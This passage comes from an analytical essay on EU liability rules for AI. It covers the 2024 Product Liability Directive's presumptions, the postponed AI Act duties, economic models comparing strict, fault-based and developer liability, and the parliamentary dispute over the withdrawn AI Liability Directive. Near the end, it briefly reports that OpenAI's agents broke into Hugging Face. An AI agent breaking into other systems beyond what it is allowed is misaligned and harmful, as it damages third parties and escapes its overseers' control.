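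Presumptions can also improve the evidence. Guerra and colleagues (2022) note that in some European countries, presumptions of negligence have led to widespread use of dashcams and vehicle recorders, and insurers offer discounts to drivers who install them. An AI producer that expects to have to rebut a presumption has a similar reason to keep good logs.

### The incentive not to investigate

Better access to evidence could make companies even more reluctant to investigate safer designs, a problem Buiten takes from Steven Shavell. Article 9 lets a victim with a plausible claim obtain incriminating findings that the company might otherwise have kept to itself.

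Suppose an inexpensive internal study would show that the robot needs the €40 test. If the producer never commissions the study, victims have a 0.3 probability of recovering damages, and the producer expects to pay €30. If it commissions the study and ignores the result, victims can obtain the report, which raises the probability to 0.7 and the expected payment to €70. If it acts on the study, it pays at least €40 for the test. The producer therefore spends least by not commissioning the study, although testing would leave society €10 better off.

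Presumptions can reverse this. If they raise *q* to 0.6 even without an internal report, staying ignorant costs the producer €60, while studying the risk and testing the robot costs about €45 if *e* is 0.1, plus the small cost of the study. So disclosure alone probably worsens the problem Shavell described, but disclosure combined with presumptions need not, as long as a producer without records is at least as easy to sue as one with incriminating records.

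Article 10 achieves this only in part. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it does not cover studies that nobody carried out. Judges will need to distinguish producers that hide test results from those that have none. A lack of testing can still hurt a producer, because it cannot rely on its own ignorance for the development risk defence and will have little evidence to rebut a presumption if one applies.

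Recital 46 closes part of this gap. If EU or national law requires a product to be able to record its own operation and the product cannot, the court should presume that it is defective. Whether producers benefit from ignorance therefore depends partly on what safety regulation requires them to record and test.

### Safety rules as evidence, and the postponed AI Act

Buiten welcomes the link between liability and safety rules because it indirectly brings the regulator's comparison of costs and benefits into the case. She suggests that regulators could also set requirements for interfaces, for how users override a system, and for how companies may advertise a system's autonomy.

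Breaking a relevant safety rule triggers the presumption of defect, but following all of the rules does not prove that a product is safe. Compliance excuses a producer only if it caused the defect. That seems sensible for AI, where rules are likely to lag behind the technology, but it gives producers less certainty than Buiten hoped regulation would provide.

The rules most relevant to AI do not yet apply. The EU's AI Act requires producers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test their systems and build in automatic logging. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The new Product Liability Directive applies sooner, to products launched after 8 December 2026.

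No court can have ruled on the consequences yet, so what follows is an inference from the dates. For almost a year for triage systems, and almost 20 months for medical devices, claimants will be unable to trigger the presumption by showing that a producer ignored the AI Act's high-risk duties. For example, a patient injured by a diagnostic system launched in early 2027 could not rely on the Act's logging requirement, and a manufacturer that kept no logs would have none to disclose.

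The gap may last longer for individual products, because the AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems launched before its duties begin unless their design later changes significantly. Until then, a patient could still rely on a breach of existing medical device rules or on Article 10(4). She might also argue that the public is already entitled to expect the safeguards in the AI Act, though the manufacturer would reply that lawmakers deliberately gave it more time. The cyclist is less affected, since the AI Act leaves car safety largely to separate vehicle rules.

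## How does defect-based liability compare with other models for AI?

Even a well-designed AI system causes some accidents. Under defect-based liability, its producer pays for them only if the system was defective. Other models make the producer or the user pay for this harm even without a defect. That raises the cost of using AI, which discourages people from using dangerous systems but can also discourage them from using systems that would make everyone safer.

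### Price, use and innovation

Suppose a robot costs €1,000 to supply, including all the testing that is worth its cost, and still causes €50 of expected harm. These figures are again illustrative and not Buiten's. The robot's price is €1,000 under negligence and €1,050 under strict liability, so a buyer who ignores the risk and values the robot at €1,030 buys it only under negligence. Strict liability gives the better result because the robot costs society €20 more than it is worth to her.

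Now suppose that each robot also spares other people €30 of harm, perhaps because it replaces a more dangerous machine. The purchase is then worth €1,060 in total, €10 more than it costs society. But the buyer considers only her own €1,030, so strict liability blocks a worthwhile purchase. Buiten's point about external benefits is that strict liability makes producers pay for the harm AI causes even though nobody pays them for the harm it prevents.

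Defect-based liability can produce either price, depending on how readily courts find a defect.

The argument from external benefits works only if buyers don't already receive the benefit. Buiten and colleagues note that most jurisdictions impose strict liability for driving a car. If a self-driving car causes €30 less harm than the car it replaces, and the insurer lowers the owner's premium by €30, the owner already takes the benefit into account. The argument is therefore strongest where the people who now do the job don't pay in full for their mistakes.

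A government could also keep strict liability and pay a subsidy of €30 per robot. The buyer would then pay €1,020 and make the worthwhile purchase, while someone who values the robot at only €1,010 would rightly decline. Under negligence, both would buy. Buiten and colleagues similarly write that strict liability strengthens the case for public support of innovation. However, the government would have to estimate how much harm each system prevents.

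Strict liability can also deter a company from entering the market. Buiten and colleagues imagine a failure that would cause €1 million of harm. The efficient probability of failure is 1%, but the company's system has a 5% chance of failing. Strict liability makes the company pay the full €1 million after a failure, while a fault-based rule could make it pay only €800,000, because four fifths of the risk is excess.

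Before any failure, the company expects to pay €50,000 under strict liability and €40,000 under the fault-based rule. Reducing the risk to 1% saves it €40,000 under either rule, so it has the same incentive to be careful. But under strict liability, the company still expects to pay €10,000 even if it is careful. That could keep a useful product off the market if its developer captures only part of the benefit to society.

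The fault-based rule requires courts to know both probabilities. They rarely will when a failure is rare and harms many people at once, so Buiten and colleagues prefer strict liability for such cases on practical grounds. They also warn that start-ups may go bankrupt and leave victims unpaid. Compulsory insurance would help, but an insured company has less reason to prevent accidents. Liability can also encourage innovation, because companies develop safer technology to avoid paying damages, and customers adopt products more readily when they trust them.

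### What the formal models find

Dawid and Muehlheusser (2022), whom Buiten cites, modelled a single producer of self-driving cars that sets its price and invests in safety over time. They found that stricter liability hampers the cars' spread and can slow the overall rise in their safety. One possible reason for the slowdown is that a producer that sells fewer cars has less to gain from improving them. The result does not show that this usually happens, and a producer facing competitors might behave differently.

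In the 2022 model by Friehe and colleagues, buyers consider only the expected harm to themselves. This assumption leads to the result that negligence can be the better rule when buyers are imperfectly informed and much of the harm falls on third parties. Daughety and Reinganum (2014) had found that strict liability is better when only the buyer is hurt and harm depends on how much the product is used. Together, the results suggest that a home-care robot that mostly endangers its owner may need a stricter rule than a delivery robot that mostly endangers pedestrians. This is surprising because harm to bystanders is usually the strongest reason to make producers pay.

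Neither model includes a user who can check the AI system's work. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) adds one. A professional, such as an engineer, chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may injure other people. He can buy a recommendation from an AI system and pay to check it. The system's reliability is the probability that its answer rests on sound information. Otherwise, it guesses and is right half the time. The developer can spend money to improve reliability, but the user cannot observe whether it has.

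If the user is liable, he bears all the harm, so he chooses and checks efficiently. But the developer has no reason to improve the system, because it pays no damages and cannot charge more for quality that buyers cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in improving the system, but the user may become careless. The better rule depends on how reliable the technology already is.

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical example. The risky option is worth 4 to the user. It has a 30% chance of turning out badly, which causes harm of 20 to others and a reputational loss of 4 to the user. Checking costs 0.2 and detects 80% of unreliable answers. Their formulas imply the following behaviour.

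| Reliability before any investment | If the user is liable | If the developer is liable | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 14% | He does not use the system | The developer does not sell it | No difference |
| About 14% to 65% | He checks favourable answers | He would follow them unchecked | User liability |
| About 65% to 89% | He checks favourable answers | He follows them unchecked, but the developer improves the system | Developer liability |
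| Above about 89% | He follows them unchecked | He follows them unchecked, but the developer improves the system | Developer liability |

Developer liability becomes better once reliability reaches 65%, although checking would remain worthwhile up to 89%. At 65%, a liable developer raises reliability to about 76%, which makes up for the lost checking. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as AI improves. In their model, developer liability is always better for activities that are safe enough to be worthwhile even without advice.

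Users who fear for their reputation, as many doctors do, behave less predictably. If the developer is liable, they may check too much, or avoid an AI system that they would have used and checked had they been liable themselves. Better checking by users can also lead a developer to invest less in preventing errors, because it expects users to catch them.

Another rule in the model makes the developer pay only if the user checked the answer. This resembles Buiten's view that informed users who fail to take care should bear the loss. The rule narrows the case for user liability but leads to too much checking. If courts cannot see what a check revealed, some users will check only to shift liability, and then take the risk even after finding the answer unreliable.

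The trade-off disappears if buyers can observe a system's accuracy. User liability then gives both sides the right incentives, because the developer can charge more for a better system. This strengthens Buiten's case for certification if the certificate measures the accuracy that matters to users. However, the model has no defect test, since a liable developer pays whenever a user follows a wrong favourable recommendation and someone is hurt. The model can therefore help decide who should pay, but not which errors should count as defects.

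### Four alternatives to the Directive

The table compares the 2024 Directive with four other models. Under all of them, the victim must also prove the harm.

| Model | Who pays | What else the victim must prove | Effect on care | Effect on use and innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect-based liability (2024 Directive) | Producer | Defect and causal link, with presumptions | Producer meets the expected level of safety; an injured user who was careless may recover less | Price leaves out harm from non-defective systems |
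| Fault with eased proof (AI Liability Directive) | Whoever was careless, including the user | Usually fault; courts can presume part of the causal link | Both sides take care if courts can define it | Careful companies owe nothing, so prices stay lower |
| Strict liability for users of high-risk AI (European Parliament, 2020) | User | That the AI system caused the harm | User supervises and updates; producer has less direct reason to improve | Users bear the full risk and may avoid even beneficial systems |
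| Strict producer liability without a defect | Producer | That the AI system caused the harm | Producer takes even precautions that courts cannot observe; users may relax | Price includes all harm, which may deter innovation |
| US product liability | Producer | For a manufacturing defect, a departure from the intended design; for a design defect, usually a reasonable alternative | Strict for manufacturing, close to negligence for design | Price leaves out most harm from reasonable designs |

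The draft AI Liability Directive would have kept liability based on fault but made it easier for victims to prove their case against anyone whose carelessness led an AI system to cause harm, including a hospital that used a diagnostic system against its instructions. Victims would normally still have had to prove fault. Courts could then have presumed that the fault influenced what the AI system did, if this was reasonably likely. They would have presumed fault itself only if the defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence. The draft was therefore more limited than the presumption of fault for AI operators that De Chiara and colleagues describe.

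Buiten and colleagues suggest that victims may prefer a presumption of fault and causation even to strict liability, which still requires them to prove what caused their injury. Deciding what counts as careless is the harder problem. If a system works without supervision, its user may have nothing to do except maintain it and decide when to use it, and a presumption does little to settle whether relying on such a system was careless.

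In October 2020, the European Parliament recommended a separate regime of strict liability for users of high-risk AI, whom EU papers call "operators". It proposed listing all high-risk systems in an annex to the law and reviewing the list at least every six months. It defined high risk by the severity and likelihood of harm, the system's autonomy and the way people use it.

Strict liability for users compensates victims even when monitoring could not have prevented the accident. It also resembles the liability that many countries impose on the owners of animals, which are similarly unpredictable. But Buiten and colleagues point out that AI is often expected to be safer than what it replaces, and strict liability may overburden its users. They also expect disputes over whether a device counts as AI and whether it is high-risk, since the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous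 in another. Self-driving cars and medical devices already have their own rules, so a general regime might cover few systems. They would consider strict liability for users only in particular sectors or applications.

Buiten and colleagues want producers and users to share responsibility, but dividing the damages between them can weaken both sides' incentives. Suppose that the risk of a €1 million accident falls from 5% to 3% only if the producer and the user both take care, which reduces the expected loss by €20,000. If the producer's precautions cost €12,000 and the user's cost €5,000, both should take them, because the total of €17,000 is less than the loss avoided. (The two precaution costs are illustrative; the other figures come from Buiten and colleagues.) But if each side owes half the damages, the producer would spend €12,000 to save only €10,000, so it does not take care.

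Buiten and colleagues calculate that each side should owe €400,000 after an accident if the risk was 5%, and nothing if it was 3%. Care then saves each side the full €20,000 if the other is careful too. The victim receives at most €800,000, and nothing if both sides were careful. A court would again need to know the probabilities, which limits the rule's practical use.

Lawmakers could add strict producer liability without a defect requirement to the existing rules, but only for fully autonomous systems. The producer designs how the system learns, decides when it is safe enough to sell and profits from the sale. Removing the defect requirement would also address a criticism of the new Directive in the 2025 study for the European Parliament. A cyclist hit by a self-driving car would not have to argue about how safe the car should have been.

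The argument over whether a system was defective would not disappear in every case, though. If a diagnostic system misses a tumour, it has caused harm only in the sense that a better diagnosis would have prevented some of the harm from the tumour. A court would still have to ask which diagnosis to compare the system's with, which is close to asking whether the system was defective.

Buiten and colleagues reject liability for all AI harm because it ignores the benefits to others and places too little responsibility on owners. They also argue that producers could easily avoid a rule for fully autonomous products by no longer describing them that way and adding long manuals telling users to supervise. This objection is persuasive if the producer's own description determines which rule applies. Lawmakers could avoid much of the problem by basing the rule on what the system does and whether a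 person could realistically intervene.

American product liability varies the standard by type of defect, which fits Buiten's principle that liability should follow control. But in 2022, Buiten and her colleagues warned against bringing this distinction into EU law by keeping strict liability for manufacturing defects and applying a presumption of fault to design and instructions. Because AI defects mostly lie in the design, AI producers would then face weaker liability than producers of other goods. Buiten and her colleagues preferred to decide what failure rate is acceptable across all copies of a system. Buiten's 2024 paper is more favourable to the American approach, but the warning still applies to the risk-utility test it proposes.

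### The dispute over the AI Liability Directive

The Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave a more practical reason when the European Parliament debated AI on 22 October 2026. He said that the Commission had supported the directive, but national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight, and that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

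Socialists and Greens want new legislation. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that AI companies should be held liable just as a manufacturer is when its phone charger explodes. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, and that more regulation would be a mistake while European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors. But the centre-right is not entirely united, as the German conservative Axel Voss included liability requirements in his proposal for international AI inspections.

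Van Sparrentak understates what the new Product Liability Directive does. Someone injured by defective AI software will be able to sue its producer much as they could sue the maker of the charger. Kokalari relies on the AI Act, but Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate it, points out that fines punish companies without compensating victims. He also argues that the withdrawal leaves victims with unresolved problems in proving fault and causation.

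Recent incidents show that the Product Liability Directive does not cover some harm from AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face cannot claim under the Directive, because only natural persons can. The Directive also generally exempts a manufacturer that has neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so it may not cover harm during testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI governance, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the European Parliament think the law has gaps on harm from companies' experiments. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers testing and development. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also proposed a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks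 on their own.

Reviving the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would help only partly. Victims can already sue for carelessness under national law, including over products that have not been sold. The directive would have made such claims easier to prove, but it would not have created a new right to compensation. Its withdrawal therefore matters most to people who have a claim in principle but cannot prove it, and to businesses and others whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive.

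The competitiveness argument is also weaker against this proposal than against strict liability. In the €1,000 example, a careful producer would still sell its robot for €1,000 under a fault-based rule if courts judged care accurately. Companies would face legal costs and some mistaken judgments, and could not be sure in advance how much care a court would demand. But without a common directive, they also have to deal with different national rules on fault and proof.
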